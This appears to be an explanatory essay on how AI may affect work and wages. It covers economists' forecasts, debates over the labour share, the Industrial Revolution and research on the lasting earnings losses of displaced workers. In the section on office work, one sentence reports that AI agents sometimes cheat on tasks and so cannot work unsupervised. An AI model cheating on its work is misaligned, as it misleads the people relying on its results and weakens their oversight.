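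Churn has risen since the calm period and was higher between 2010 and 2022 than in any decade since the 1970s, although part of the increase reflects the pandemic and a window of twelve years rather than ten. Retail lost 850,000 sales jobs between 2013 and 2023, while the number of people stocking shelves and filling orders grew by about a million. Science, technology, engineering and mathematics jobs rose from 6.5 percent of employment in 2010 to nearly 10 percent in 2024.

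Occupations that grow in one period can shrink in the next. Office and administrative work expanded as factory employment declined, but its share of employment fell by 12 percent in the 2000s and by another 22 percent between 2012 and 2022. Churn also measures jobs rather than people, so it does not show whether a dismissed sales assistant found warehouse work or how her pay changed.

### What economists forecast

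*Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey, conducted between October 2025 and February 2026, of what several groups expected AI to do to the American economy. The final sample had 69 economists, 52 AI experts from companies and policy organisations, 38 "superforecasters" (people with outstanding forecasting records) and 401 members of the public. The questionnaire took eight hours on average, and the experts earned $100 an hour. Philip Trammell, who argues for lock-in, co-wrote the survey.

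The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* describes the economists it surveyed as "leading economists", but only two came from the group that the researchers had recruited as well known. Most worked on growth and technology, and about a third on AI. Only about 3 percent of the invited experts finished the survey. The economists who did were younger and more often European than those invited, so the researchers reweighted the answers to correct for this.

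Respondents gave probabilities for three scenarios of what AI would be able to do by the end of 2030:

- **Slow:** AI is a capable assistant. It can write a literature review like a good doctoral student and handle half of the freelance programming jobs that take an experienced person a day.
- **Moderate:** AI can do almost all five-day programming jobs, laboratories run by AI make rapid advances in areas such as solar cells, and robotaxis can drive anywhere people can.
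- **Rapid:** AI surpasses people at most mental and physical tasks. It outperforms all freelance programmers, paralegals and customer service agents, shortens years of research to months or days, and controls robots that can help in any home or factory.

An ability counted only if AI was as cheap and reliable as a person, but companies did not need to be using it yet. The rapid scenario therefore comes close to full automation without reaching it. On average, economists gave it a 14 percent chance, compared with 47 percent for moderate progress and 39 percent for slow. AI experts gave rapid progress a 16 percent chance, and the public gave it 18 percent.

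The table shows the economists' median forecasts for 2050. The "overall" column reflects their own views of how likely each scenario is.

| Measure | Recent figure | 2050, overall | 2050, slow | 2050, rapid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adults working or looking for work | 62.6% | 58.3% | 59.2% | 55.0% |
| Wealth held by the richest tenth | 71.2% | 75.0% | 73.1% | 80.0% |
| Labour share | 55.5% | 50.0% | 52.0% | 45.0% |
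| Median household income, adjusted for inflation | $80,610 | $93,175 | $91,864 | $100,000 |
| Annual economic growth | 2.4% | 2.5% | 2.0% | 3.5% |

Even if AI progresses rapidly, economists expect most adults to be in the labour force and unemployment to be only 6 percent. Karger and colleagues attribute roughly ten million lost jobs to AI in that case, based on the gap between the slow and rapid forecasts. Economists most often explained their growth forecasts by citing the decades that passed before electricity, cars and personal computers raised productivity. They also mentioned shortages of energy, chips and data centres.

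Work is far from disappearing in these forecasts, but ordinary households' incomes grow much more slowly than the economy. In the rapid scenario, the economy grows to about 2.3 times its current size by 2050, while median household income rises by only a quarter. AI experts expect faster growth than economists do (5.3 percent a year) but a lower median income ($95,000). None of these measures tracks individuals or families, so they cannot be used to tell whether the same people would stay at the bottom.

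Karger and colleagues stress that such changes have historical parallels. The richest tenth last held 80 percent of American wealth in the late 1930s, and labour force participation was below 60 percent before women entered paid work in large numbers. The second parallel is weak because a rate of 55 percent would be lower than in any year since the official monthly figures began in 1948. Many people outside the labour force then were also married women supported by their husbands' wages.

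The economists were also very unsure. The median economist's 80 percent range for participation after rapid progress ran from 45.5 to 61 percent. When Karger and colleagues pooled everyone's answers, they estimated about a one in seven chance that participation would fall below 45 percent, which would mean tens of millions of people leaving the labour force.

### Why economists disagree

Karger and colleagues found that economists disagree much more about AI's economic effects than about how fast it will improve. In forecasts of labour force participation in 2050, disagreement about what would happen within a given scenario for AI progress made up 40 percent of the total variation, while disagreement about how likely the scenarios were made up 0.2 percent. Nearly all the rest was individual economists' own uncertainty. These results contradict the economist Tom Cunningham's 2025 argument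 that forecasters disagree mostly about the speed of AI progress.

Economists' disagreement about participation after rapid progress affects the overall forecast more than their disagreement about how likely rapid progress is. The middle half of economists put the chance of rapid progress between 6.7 and 20 percent. If everyone expected 55 percent participation after rapid progress and 59 percent otherwise, that range would change the overall forecast by only about half a percentage point. The middle half of forecasts for participation after rapid progress ran from 50 to 60 percent. If everyone agreed on a 14 percent chance of rapid progress, that range would change the overall forecast by 1.4 points, and the full ten-point disagreement would remain if rapid progress happened.

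The method probably understates disagreement about AI itself. It combines the slow and moderate scenarios, and two people who both imagine "rapid" progress may be imagining different capabilities. The scenarios also stop at 2030, so if one economist expects AI to keep improving until 2050 and another expects it to stall, their disagreement appears to be about economics. That last problem does not affect the forecasts for 2030, where disagreement about AI's effects still accounted for 12 percent of the variation in participation, compared with 0.2 percent for disagreement about AI itself.

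### How the forecasts have held up

AI has improved quickly since the survey. In October, *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) reviewed 18 months of predictions and found that superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress the most. AI experts had done better but were still too cautious. Todd's own forecast, which was higher than most, was that AI would score 32 percent on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics, by the end of 2026. It reached 94 percent by September. In a December 2024 survey, the median AI researcher did not expect AI to solve a famous open problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem, until about 2054. Todd writes that AI seems to have solved one in September 2026.

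Forecasters have sometimes been more accurate. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* reviews an earlier set of predictions for the end of 2025. The median forecast for FrontierMath was 40 percent, and the result was 40.7 percent. The largest error was on a cybersecurity test, where AI scored 20 percentage points above the forecast.

These errors suggest that the 14 percent chance the economists gave rapid progress was too low, but they are weaker evidence about the economists' other forecasts. Todd notes that most forecasters correctly expected no large effect on economic output or employment by now. He expected the same, despite being more optimistic about AI than most, so the lack of an effect so far does little to show who is right about 2050.

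A higher chance of rapid progress would not change the economists' central forecast much. If they gave the rapid scenario 60 percent, the moderate one 30 percent and the slow one 10 percent, the weighted average of their median forecasts would be a participation rate of about 56 percent in 2050, compared with 57.6 percent at their original odds. Another panel, surveyed in February 2026, gave rapid progress a higher probability, but its economists also forecast 55 percent participation if it happened. The panel's computer scientists forecast 50 percent, with a one in ten chance of about 41 percent or less.

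## Whether human labour would stay scarce

The economists surveyed by Karger and colleagues expect most adults to keep working even if AI improves rapidly, but Trammell and Patel expect nearly all income to go to owners of capital eventually. They disagree mainly about whether production would still need people once very capable machines became plentiful.

### What older machines show

Accumulating capital raises capital owners' share of income only if the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour is above 1. At an elasticity of 0.5, firms use 5 percent more machinery per worker when wages rise by 10 percent relative to the cost of renting machines.

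Trammell and Patel rely on a review of 77 studies, *The Elasticity of Substitution Between Capital and Labour in the US Economy* (Knoblach, Roessler and Zwerschke, 2020), which puts the long-run elasticity for the whole economy between 0.45 and 0.87. Estimates for most individual industries are similar. At those values, if capital's share of income started at one third, doubling the capital per worker would reduce it to between 18 and 31 percent.

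The true figure may be lower still. In *Measuring Capital-Labor Substitution*, Gechert, Havranek and colleagues (2021) collected 3,186 estimates of the elasticity from 121 studies, which average 0.9. The least precise studies tended to report the highest elasticities, which suggests that researchers and journals favoured large, statistically significant results. Correcting for this lowers the average to 0.5. Giving more weight to studies that compare industries rather than countries, and that use data on what capital earns, lowers it further to 0.3. Gechert and colleagues admit that choosing the best methods is subjective, but correcting for publication bias alone leaves the average well below 1.

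This is strong evidence that labour has been scarce, but the machines in the data needed operators. A haulage firm that already has one lorry per driver gains little from a second, so its elasticity is low. If lorries could drive themselves, the same firm could keep adding them. The estimates reflect what machines could do when economists collected the data, and the elasticity can change as machines become able to do more.

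*Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (Korinek and Suh, 2024) ranks tasks by the computing power a machine would need to do them. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, roughly means AI that can do any work people can.) In this model, some work always remains for people if human tasks can be endlessly complex, but machines eventually do everything if that complexity has a limit, perhaps because the brain's computing power is finite. *Economic Growth under Transformative AI* (Trammell and Korinek, 2023) reviews growth models and concludes that fully automating production would greatly speed up growth and lower the labour share. Both have been fairly steady for generations, so no one could predict such a change from past data.

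### Office work and physical work

AI is already very capable at work done on a computer. AI agents often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, they write most of the code at the leading AI companies, and they have proved famous mathematical conjectures. They still make mistakes and sometimes cheat, so companies cannot let them run an office unsupervised.

Driverless taxis carry passengers in several cities and robots move goods around warehouses, but no robot can do the whole job of a plumber or a care assistant. *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025) explores what would happen if physical work stayed harder to automate than cognitive work. The title refers to the roboticist Hans Moravec, who observed that some things a toddler can do are harder for machines than things adults find difficult. In the paper's model, people stay necessary if growth depends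 on even one physical task that no amount of computing power can automate. If computing power is limited, it is enough that automating the task would take a very large amount of it.

That would keep some labour scarce, but not necessarily the labour of an accountant who loses her job. She would have to retrain, and if millions of office workers did the same, they would hold down pay in the trades they joined.

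Offices may also still need people to check AI's work. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) argues that the real limit on growth is human verification rather than the cost of automation, because unchecked AI work can look useful while doing damage. This seems right for work whose errors take years to appear, such as drafting contracts. It is less convincing where software can do the checking, as it now does for many mathematical proofs.

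### A rising capital share and a share of 100 percent

Albrecht finds it plausible that AI will make substitution easier and raise the capital share. But he objects that Trammell and Patel move from a rising share to one of nearly 100 percent without showing that capital would keep growing. Investors want a reward for waiting, which he estimates at 3 to 5 percent a year, and they also have to recover the value their machines lose. They stop adding capital when the next machine would earn less than the two combined. Labour's share can approach zero only if the return stays above that level however much capital already exists.

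He describes three scenarios:

| Scenario | Can machines easily replace workers? | Does capital stop growing? | Capital share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Historical | No | Yes | About 30–40% |
| Transition | Yes | Yes, at a higher level | Perhaps 50–70% |
| Zero labour share | Yes | No | Approaches 100% |

Suppose a country's capital is worth three years of output and earns a third of national income, a return of about 11 percent a year before depreciation. AI then raises the elasticity of substitution to 2. In the production function used earlier, the return falls as capital accumulates, but never below 3.7 percent. If investors require a 3 percent return after depreciation of 5 percent, they need 8 percent before depreciation. They stop adding capital per worker when it has roughly tripled and the capital share is 46 percent. For capital per worker to grow forever, AI would also have to make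 each machine more than twice as productive.

Albrecht adds that fast progress raises the return AI equipment must earn, because a computer chip that works perfectly still loses value when a better one comes out. If the equipment lost 30 percent of its value each year and investors wanted another 3 percent for waiting, it would have to earn 33 percent a year. In the example above, machines would need to be about nine times as productive to earn that return forever.

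He thinks labour's share could also reach zero if machines and people were perfect substitutes, because labour would then be worthless however much capital existed. But in the standard model the wage stays where it was, as in the earlier table, and labour's share falls to zero only if capital keeps growing.

### How strong the objection is

The point about obsolescence is weaker than it looks, because the same progress that lowers the value of old machines also makes new ones cheaper. Suppose a $100 machine does work worth $20 a year, a return of 20 percent, which is below the 33 percent hurdle. If the price of equivalent machines falls by 30 percent a year, one costs $49 after two years, and the same work earns a return of 41 percent. If progress stops instead, machines no longer become obsolete and the hurdle drops. Either way, a temporarily high hurdle cannot keep capital from growing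 in the long run.

AI equipment does not always lose value quickly, either. In June 2026, Patel pointed out in *Economics of AGI episode w Alex Imas and Phil Trammell* that Nvidia's H100 chip cost more to rent than it had three years earlier, although much better chips had come out since. More capable AI had made computing power more useful. The higher price may not last, since chipmakers could catch up with demand and end the shortage.

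Returns might also be far above 33 percent. Forethought, a research organisation that studies the effects of advanced AI, published an interview estimating that an economy with free labour could double roughly every year. The estimate is based on data on what each industry buys from the others. After ten doublings, the economy would be about a thousand times larger. Albrecht could still be right that land, energy or something else eventually stops the process, but by then labour's share might be tiny.

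A much smaller change could also do harm. Suppose the poorer half of the population gets 20 percent of all wages and 2 percent of all capital income. With a labour share of 60 percent, it gets 12.8 percent of national income. With a labour share of 30 percent, it gets 7.4 percent, which is halfway to the 2 percent it would get if labour's share were zero. Average pay would also fall unless output per worker at least doubled. In Albrecht's middle scenario, people could still save from their wages and move up economically, but it would take longer.

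### Whether people would run out of uses for machines

The $100 machine example assumed that buyers would keep paying $20 a year for its work. Albrecht doubts such assumptions because consumers may care little about the trillionth chip. Trammell jokes that Moore's law, the long-running improvement in chips, can also be read as the value of a computation halving every 18 months. The number of transistors has grown enormously without computing coming to dominate spending in the economy.

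If people got all the machine-made goods they wanted, they might spend the rest of their money on human work. Alex Imas, an economist at Google DeepMind, calls services in which customers value human involvement the "relational sector". In one of his experiments, people bidding real money for a unique art print valued it much more highly if a person had made it than if AI had. When 500 copies existed, the price of the human-made print dropped a lot, but the price of the AI print did not change. This suggests that people pay for a connection with the artist, though an experiment on art is weak evidence of how much they would pay for a human accountant.

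Trammell replies that an economist in medieval Mongolia might have predicted that people would get all the horses, yogurt and yurts they could use, and would then spend their growing incomes on singers. Instead, people invented many new things to buy, and singers still get a negligible share of spending. He expects AI to keep inventing new goods too. Imas agrees that this could drive labour's share to zero if such goods appeared quickly enough, and complains that economists lack the data on demand to settle the question.

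### What people would earn if computers could do everything

Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, examines an economy in which computing power keeps growing and computers can do all work if they have enough of it. He calls work a bottleneck if the economy cannot keep growing without more of it. Energy production, logistics and science are likely examples. He calls other work, such as fine dining or live performance, "supplementary" because the economy can grow without it.

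In this model, computers eventually do all bottleneck work, since the economy needs ever more of it and the number of people is fixed. People can still help with it or do supplementary work. Output becomes a sum:

output = A × (computing power + computing power that human work saves)

Here A is what an extra unit of computing power adds to output. A worker earns only the value of the computing power needed to replace him, however rich everyone else becomes, just as the teacher's pay could not exceed the value of the machine time she saved. People in supplementary jobs that computers don't do earn even less than it would cost to replace them, because too many workers are available for those jobs.

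Labour's share of income falls as computing power grows. Restrepo cites estimates that a human brain performs 10^16 to 10^18 operations per second and that the world's computers could perform about 10^21. If human work required as much computing power as a brain has, four billion workers would be worth 40,000 to 4 million times as much as all those computers. If computing power doubled every year, computers would catch up in about 15 to 22 years. Labour would still get half of all income then, but only about 0.1 percent ten years later. These timelines are only illustrative, because AI may need far less computing power than a brain to do the same job.

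Restrepo proves that total wages would be at least as high in absolute terms as before AGI. If they were lower, some workers could set up a zone without AI, produce what they used to, and earn their old wages.

The proof concerns total wages, so some workers could lose a lot while others gained. It also compares an AGI economy with one that has no computing power, rather than with today's. Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025), in *Discussion*, therefore doubt that workers would necessarily gain in moving from today's economy to an AGI one. They note that wages have tended to fall when machines took over the most expert parts of a job.

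The zone without AI would also need land, energy and materials, and Restrepo accepts that his proof fails if the AGI economy uses up resources that workers need. Suppose a worker earns $50,000 and spends all of it, including $15,000 on housing. If AI halves the price of everything else but competition for land triples the cost of housing, the same standard of living costs $62,500, so the worker is poorer unless their wage rises too.

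How wages get there depends on what limits AI. If the limit is computing power, companies automate gradually and total wages do not fall along the way. If the limit is which tasks AI is able to do, pay in an occupation can drop suddenly when a new system can do the work. Workers in the last occupations to be automated would, by luck, earn very high pay before losing it.

Thompson and colleagues think the transition could be slow. They cite computer vision research estimating that people would stay cheaper than AI at many tasks for decades, even if the cost of automation halved every year. Their other evidence is out of date. In October 2025 they pointed to a reasoning test, ARC-AGI-2, on which the best AI scored 16 percent and people averaged 62 percent. AI systems passed the human average within months.

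Restrepo's title refers to his conclusion that nobody would notice if half of all people stopped working. Workers in such an economy could have jobs and tolerable wages but gain nothing by striking.

### The slow recovery in early industrial Britain

Britain's Industrial Revolution is the best-known case in which machines may have made an economy richer for decades before most workers benefited. David Ricardo, who lived through part of it, at first believed that machinery helped every class. But in the third edition of his *Principles of Political Economy* (1821), he wrote that it was "often very injurious to the interests of the class of labourers".

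Ricardo's example is a capitalist who spends £13,000 a year on employing workers. One year he has half of them build a machine instead of producing food and other necessities. The machine is worth what they would have produced, so he is no poorer. But after taking his usual £2,000 profit, he has only £5,500 left to employ workers the following year, and many lose their jobs. Ricardo thought employment could recover if the machine raised profits and the owner saved them. He also warned against discouraging machinery, because capital would then go abroad.

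Imas notes that Ricardo was right that machines would take over much of the work of his time, but did not foresee that people would spend the savings from cheaper goods on services. In 2026, the share of Americans of prime working age who had jobs was the highest on record apart from the peak around 2000.

But the recovery took a long time. Robert Allen, in *Engels' Pause* (2009), reports that British output per worker rose by 46 percent between 1780 and 1840, while real wages rose by only 12 percent. Between 1840 and 1900, output per worker rose by 90 percent and wages by 123 percent. Allen argues that new technology created a demand for more capital than Britain had. Profits rose, and capital owners reinvested them. Once enough capital had accumulated, it raised the demand for workers and wages caught up. That last step depends on people being needed to work the machines, so full automation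 could bring slow wage growth without the later recovery.

Handloom weavers suffered most. Their number grew to about 240,000 by the 1820s, because machines had made yarn cheap and more weavers were needed to turn it into cloth. Typical earnings fell from about 20 shillings a week in 1806 to 8 shillings in 1820 and 6 shillings in the early 1830s, a much steeper fall than in prices. By 1850 only some 40,000 to 50,000 weavers were left. Britain had only about 14,000 power looms in 1820, when most of the fall in pay had already happened, so machines were not the only cause. Weaving was also easy to learn, and too many people had taken it up. Displaced office workers could crowd into the remaining trades in the same way.

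Historians still argue about how long wages stagnated. Peter Lindert and Jeffrey Williamson estimated in 1983 that real wages nearly doubled between 1820 and 1850. Charles Feinstein's *Pessimism Perpetuated* (1998) used more complete price data and found that the average working-class family's standard of living rose by less than 15 percent between the 1780s and the 1850s. Gregory Clark (2005) then produced a more optimistic series, and Allen disputed its price index.

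Owners may not have taken the gains. In *Slow real wage growth during the Industrial Revolution* (2022), Nicholas Crafts compared wages with the prices of what British workers produced, rather than the prices of what they bought. Measured this way, pay roughly kept up with productivity, and labour's share of income changed little. Workers gained slowly because productivity grew slowly and the things they bought became more expensive relative to what they produced. If Crafts is right, Britain is weak evidence that machines shift income from workers to owners, though it is still good evidence that ordinary people may have to wait half a century for a new technology to make them much better off.

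### What the labour share shows now

Workers in American businesses outside farming received 52.7 percent of output in the third quarter of 2026, the lowest share in any quarter since the series began in 1947, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026). Output per hour grew at an annual rate of 4.9 percent in that quarter, while hourly pay grew at 2.8 percent before adjusting for inflation.

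Another measure, the Commerce Department's figure for employees' pay and benefits in the whole economy, fell to 49.6 percent of gross domestic income in the same quarter. 2026 may be the first year since 1929 in which it is below half, according to Main Street Independent's *Workers' share of US income falls to 49.6% in third quarter* (2026). In the European Union, employees' pay was about 48 percent of GDP in 2024, according to Eurostat, and had changed little in twenty years. European companies use much the same technology, so technology alone probably does not explain the American decline.

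When labour receives less than half of gross income, owners keep only part of the rest. Some of it replaces worn-out equipment, some goes to taxes on production, and some goes to self-employed people, mostly for their work. The Tax Foundation, a think tank that generally favours lower taxes, puts capital's share of American income after depreciation at 22.6 to 31.7 percent. If AI equipment becomes obsolete quickly, owners could receive a growing share of gross income but spend much of the increase on replacing chips.

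Most of the decline in the labour share also came before today's AI. Haver Analytics, a data company, calculates that the share in private business, adjusted for production taxes, fell from 69 percent in 2000 to 61 percent in 2022. It found no further fall due to AI in data up to early 2026.

Trammell proposes a more direct way to tell whether machines are starting to reproduce themselves without people. A factory may have no workers but still buy parts that people made. Suppose it sells a robot for $100, spends $60 on parts and keeps $40 as a return on its capital. If half of that $60 ultimately pays for labour, capital's share of the robot's price is 70 percent, even though the factory is fully automated. Economists call this the network-adjusted capital share. It reaches 100 percent only when no stage of the supply chain needs paid human work.

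Trammell told Patel that the figure for American computers and electronics has been stable at about 50 percent. In July 2026, the Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Tracking the economic singularity*, a set of indicators that Trammell works on, showed that this figure was flat or falling slightly. The highest figure for any industry was also flat, and lower than earlier this century.

The same tracker rates the rise in the overall capital share as "strong evidence" of an economic transformation. But it compares each indicator with its level in 2010, so a trend that began long before modern AI can receive that rating. The supply-chain figures are more informative about full automation, and they show no sign of it yet. They might not give much warning, because an industry could depend on human labour at a few stages until machines could do those too.

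## Whether workers who lose their jobs recover

National figures such as the labour share do not show what happens to individual workers who lose their jobs. Economists have followed displaced workers for decades and usually find scarring, a loss of earnings that lasts for years after a job loss or a bad start to a career. The size of the loss depends on when and where people lose their jobs, and partly on whom researchers compare them with.

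### How researchers measure the loss

To measure how much pay workers lose after a layoff, researchers compare them with similar people who kept their jobs, starting several years before the layoffs. Comparing a worker's pay just before and just after the job loss would miss much of the damage. Most workers would have had pay rises if they had kept their jobs. Firms in trouble also tend to cut overtime or send people home temporarily before they close, so pay in the last year is already too low to be a fair starting point.

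Jacobson, LaLonde and Sullivan (1993), in *Long-term earnings losses of high-seniority displaced workers*, did this using earnings that Pennsylvania employers reported for tax purposes between 1974 and 1986. The displaced workers had spent at least six years with one firm and left it between 1980 and 1986, when its workforce had shrunk by at least 30 percent from its peak. The records do not include workers' reasons for leaving, but most people who leave a firm in such decline do so because of the decline, not because of personal preference or poor work.

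The table shows average yearly earnings, in 1987 dollars, for people displaced at the end of 1981 and for people who kept their jobs.

| Period | Displaced workers | Workers who kept their jobs | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1974–79 | $21,868 | $24,672 | $2,804 |
| 1982 | $15,669 | $24,748 | $9,079 |
| 1986 | $19,759 | $27,767 | $8,008 |

The displaced workers already earned $2,804 less in the 1970s, so the layoffs cannot explain that part of the gap. The estimated loss in 1986 is the amount the gap had grown since then, about $5,200. Of that, $2,100 was a fall in the displaced workers' own pay, and $3,100 was pay growth that they missed.

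In the fifth year after losing their jobs, all workers displaced between 1980 and 1986 still earned less on average than they otherwise would have, by about 25 percent of their 1979 pay. Their earnings had hardly recovered since the third year. Unemployment accounted for at most a quarter of the total loss, and the rest came from lower earnings in new jobs. Workers from steel and other primary metals lost 40 percent, those from shops and wholesalers 29 percent, and those from finance, insurance and real estate only 3.5 percent.

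The 25 percent estimate could be too low or too high. Jacobson and colleagues left out the roughly one in four long-serving workers who never had earnings in Pennsylvania again, because some had moved to another state or become self-employed. Counting their earnings as zero would have raised the estimated loss by about 15 percentage points. But the comparison group included only people who stayed with the same employer until at least 1986, which many workers would not have done even without a mass layoff. *The Unequal Consequences of Job Loss across Countries* (Bertheau, Acabbi and colleagues, 2023) found that a requirement of this kind can double the estimated loss in its European data. The Pennsylvania figure is best read as the loss compared with having a secure job.

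Pennsylvania's steel industry was also declining. Workers displaced in Pittsburgh in 1982 were still losing 34 percent of their earnings after five years, compared with 19 percent for those displaced in Philadelphia in 1985, when jobs there were plentiful.

### What a job loss costs over twenty years

In *Recessions and the Costs of Job Loss*, Davis and von Wachter (2011) used US Social Security records from 1974 to 2008 to study men aged 50 or younger who had worked for at least three years at a firm with 50 or more employees and left when it cut its workforce by at least 30 percent. Men displaced while the economy was growing lost 25 percent of their annual earnings in the first year and about 10 percent between ten and twenty years later. Men displaced in a recession lost 39 percent at first and 15 to 20 percent later.

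Davis and von Wachter then added up each group's losses over 20 years, discounting later years at 5 percent because money received later is worth less. Men lost the equivalent of 1.4 years of their old earnings if they were displaced when national unemployment was below 6 percent, and 2.8 years if it was above 8 percent.

A steady loss shows roughly what these totals mean. A man who loses 11 percent of his earnings every year for 20 years loses 2.2 years of earnings before discounting. With discounting, the loss is:

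0.11 × (1 + 1/1.05 + 1/1.05² + … + 1/1.05¹⁹) = 0.11 × 13.09 = 1.44 years

For a man who earned $50,000 a year, that is about $72,000. A loss of 2.8 years' earnings works out to about 21 percent a year, though the actual losses are larger at first and smaller later.

Younger men usually lose less, but much of their advantage disappears in a recession. The table gives the loss as a share of what the men would have earned if they had kept their jobs. It covers 20 years for men displaced before age 41, 15 years for men in their forties, and 10 years for the oldest group.

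| Age at displacement | Displaced in an expansion | Displaced in a recession |
|---|---|---|
| 21–30 | 7.8% | 22.0% |
| 31–40 | 6.5% | 16.0% |
| 41–50 | 15.1% | 21.9% |
| 51–60 | 23.1% | 31.1% |

Women's losses were similar to men's, at 1.5 years of earnings on average compared with 1.7.

Such estimates may overstate the losses if employers dismiss people whose pay would have stagnated anyway. To test this, researchers compared everyone at firms that had mass layoffs, including those who stayed, with everyone at other firms. A manager's choice of whom to dismiss cannot affect that comparison, and the losses were very similar. The choice of comparison group matters more, since including people who quit or who lost their jobs in smaller cuts reduces the estimated loss by about a quarter.

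These large losses fall on people who had held a job for years and lost it when their employer shrank. American employers were laying off about 9 million people every three months in 2011, and Davis and von Wachter think that many, perhaps most, job losses cause little hardship.

Davis and von Wachter cite research on men who lost stable jobs in Pennsylvania in the early 1980s. The men's death rates as much as doubled in the years immediately afterwards. The increase was smaller later on, but if it lasted for the rest of their lives, it would shorten those lives by an average of 1 to 1.5 years. Davis and von Wachter call this a very bad case because the recession was unusually deep in Pennsylvania.

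### Why pay stays low

Displaced workers earn less at first partly because they work fewer hours or stop working altogether, but most find work again. The median worker loses about as much as the average worker, so a few people who never worked again cannot account for most of the lost earnings.

Lachowska, Mas and Woodbury (2020), in *Sources of Displaced Workers' Long-Term Earnings Losses*, studied people in Washington State who lost their jobs during the Great Recession. They attribute these workers' long-term earnings losses mainly to hourly wages, which dropped when they lost their jobs and recovered slowly.

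Lachowska and colleagues attribute more than half of the hourly wage losses among displaced workers in Washington to the end of a good match between a worker and an employer. A mechanic who knows the faults of every machine in one factory, for example, may be worth more there than anywhere else. Some firms also pay almost everybody more than other firms would pay the same people, but losing that premium explained only 17 percent of the losses. About 70 percent of the displaced workers moved to employers whose premiums were at least as high, and they still took substantial pay cuts.

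Employers seem to explain more of the wage loss in Europe. Bertheau and colleagues estimated each firm's wage premium and calculated how much of the fall in daily wages came from moving to firms with lower premiums. After five years, the share ranged from 35 percent in Spain to 100 percent in Portugal. They used the same method in every country, so the range probably reflects real differences between labour markets.

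Another part of the explanation is that some skills are useful only in one industry. Five years later, Pennsylvania factory workers who left manufacturing had losses equal to 38 percent of their old earnings. The loss was still 17 percent for those who found a job in the same narrow industry, where their skills should have transferred. Jacobson and colleagues suggest that some had lost wages negotiated by a strong union, and that others had accepted low pay when they were young in return for higher pay later, but the firm shrank before they had received all of it.

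Economists' standard models of unemployment don't account for most of the earnings that workers lose after being laid off. Davis and von Wachter tested several of these models, and even the closest produced losses less than a quarter as large as the real ones. In that model, displaced workers start again in badly paid jobs but move up much faster than they do in practice. A forecast that relies on such a model will make recovery look easier than it has been.

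### How the loss differs between countries

Bertheau and colleagues compared displaced workers in seven European countries using the same definitions. The workers were at most 50 years old in the year before displacement, had held their jobs for at least three years, and lost them when a workplace with 50 or more employees closed or shrank by at least 30 percent. The study matched each displaced worker with a similar person in the same industry.

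| Country | Earnings loss after 1 year | Earnings loss after 5 years | Fall in the chance of having a job after 5 years (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Denmark | 18% | 12% | 4 |
| Sweden | 20% | 11% | 4 |
| France | 20% | 12% | 6 |
| Austria | 39% | 22% | 9 |
| Portugal | 35% | 24% | 17 |
| Italy | 40% | 28% | 18 |
| Spain | 46% | 33% | 16 |

The countries differ mainly in how many people go back to work. In Portugal, displaced workers who had a job five years later earned only about 5 percent less per day than similar workers who had not been displaced, but many had no job. In Spain, Italy and Portugal, 15 to 25 percent of people displaced in 2010 had not returned to work five years later. Women were more likely than men to stop working permanently, especially in southern Europe.

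The Spanish figures may be unusually bad because they cover only job losses from 2007 onwards, a period that includes a long slump. The Italian figures worsened from a loss of about 25 percent in the 1990s to about 40 percent in the 2010s, as more displaced workers ended up in temporary, badly paid jobs.

Differences in age, pay and industry explain little of why workers who lose their jobs fare worse in some countries than in others. Losses are smallest in Denmark and Sweden, which also have some of the most generous welfare states, but a comparison of seven countries cannot show that their policies are the reason. All seven use much the same technology, so a worker's chance of recovery must depend on much more than what machines can do.

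### When technology removes the job

Factories close because of recessions, imports and bad management as well as new machines. In *Technological Change and the Consequences of Job Loss*, Braxton and Taska (2023) tried to isolate the role of technology. They used online job advertisements to measure how quickly demand for computer and software skills grew in each occupation between 2007 and 2017, then matched this to a survey of displaced workers. Earnings fell most for workers displaced from the occupations where that demand grew fastest.

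Braxton and Taska found that this pattern came from people who changed occupation. Suppose a bookkeeper has used the same ledger system for 15 years when her firm closes. Other firms still hire bookkeepers, but they want someone who knows newer software, so she becomes a receptionist for less pay. She may not have noticed the requirements changing while she had her old job. Braxton and Taska estimate that technological change accounts for 45 percent of the fall in earnings after job loss.

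AI could affect skills differently. Software that takes instructions in ordinary language might make it easier for the bookkeeper to return to her occupation. It would also make it easier for everyone else to enter that occupation, which could lower her pay even if she found a job.

Earlier technologies have also hurt office workers. *Technology and Labor Displacement* (Kogan, Papanikolaou and colleagues, 2023) linked patents to individual workers' earnings and found that labour-saving inventions lowered the earnings of the blue-collar and white-collar workers whose work they affected, across age groups.

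#### Slow decline in Sweden

The losses look much smaller when researchers follow everyone in a declining occupation. *Individual consequences of occupational decline* (Edin, Evans and colleagues, 2023) compared Swedish workers whose occupations later shrank with similar workers whose occupations did not, accounting for cognitive and other skills. It used old employment forecasts to identify declines that people could not easily have foreseen. Occupational decline reduced average earnings over 1986 to 2013 by no more than 2 to 5 percent. The loss came from lower pay, fewer years in work, and more time in unemployment and retraining.

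Even 5 percent of 28 years' earnings is only 1.4 years of earnings, before discounting. The comparable figure for the steady 11 percent loss above is 2.2 years. Much of the difference is probably because the lower figure includes many people who never lost their jobs, since employers can shrink an occupation by not replacing those who retire or leave. Displaced workers also do relatively well in Sweden.

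However, Edin and colleagues found that workers already among the lowest paid in their occupation lost considerably more than the rest. The reassuring average also depends on slow change. If AI shrank an occupation in three years rather than thirty, retirement could absorb only a small part of the decline, and the losses would probably look more like those after mass layoffs.

#### Telephone operators

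Connecting telephone calls by hand was one of the most common jobs for American women in the early twentieth century. Between 1920 and 1940, AT&T installed mechanical switches in more than half of the American network, which let callers dial for themselves. In *Answering the Call of Automation*, Feigenbaum and Gross (2024) compared cities that switched at different times to find out what happened to the operators and to the women who would have taken the job later.

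Most of the operators' jobs disappeared, but young women who reached working age afterwards were just as likely to have a job as earlier ones. More of them took clerical or less skilled service jobs, some of which were new kinds of work. But Feigenbaum and Gross used family histories to link the census records of women who were already operators, and found that a decade later these women were more likely to be in lower-paying occupations or no longer working.

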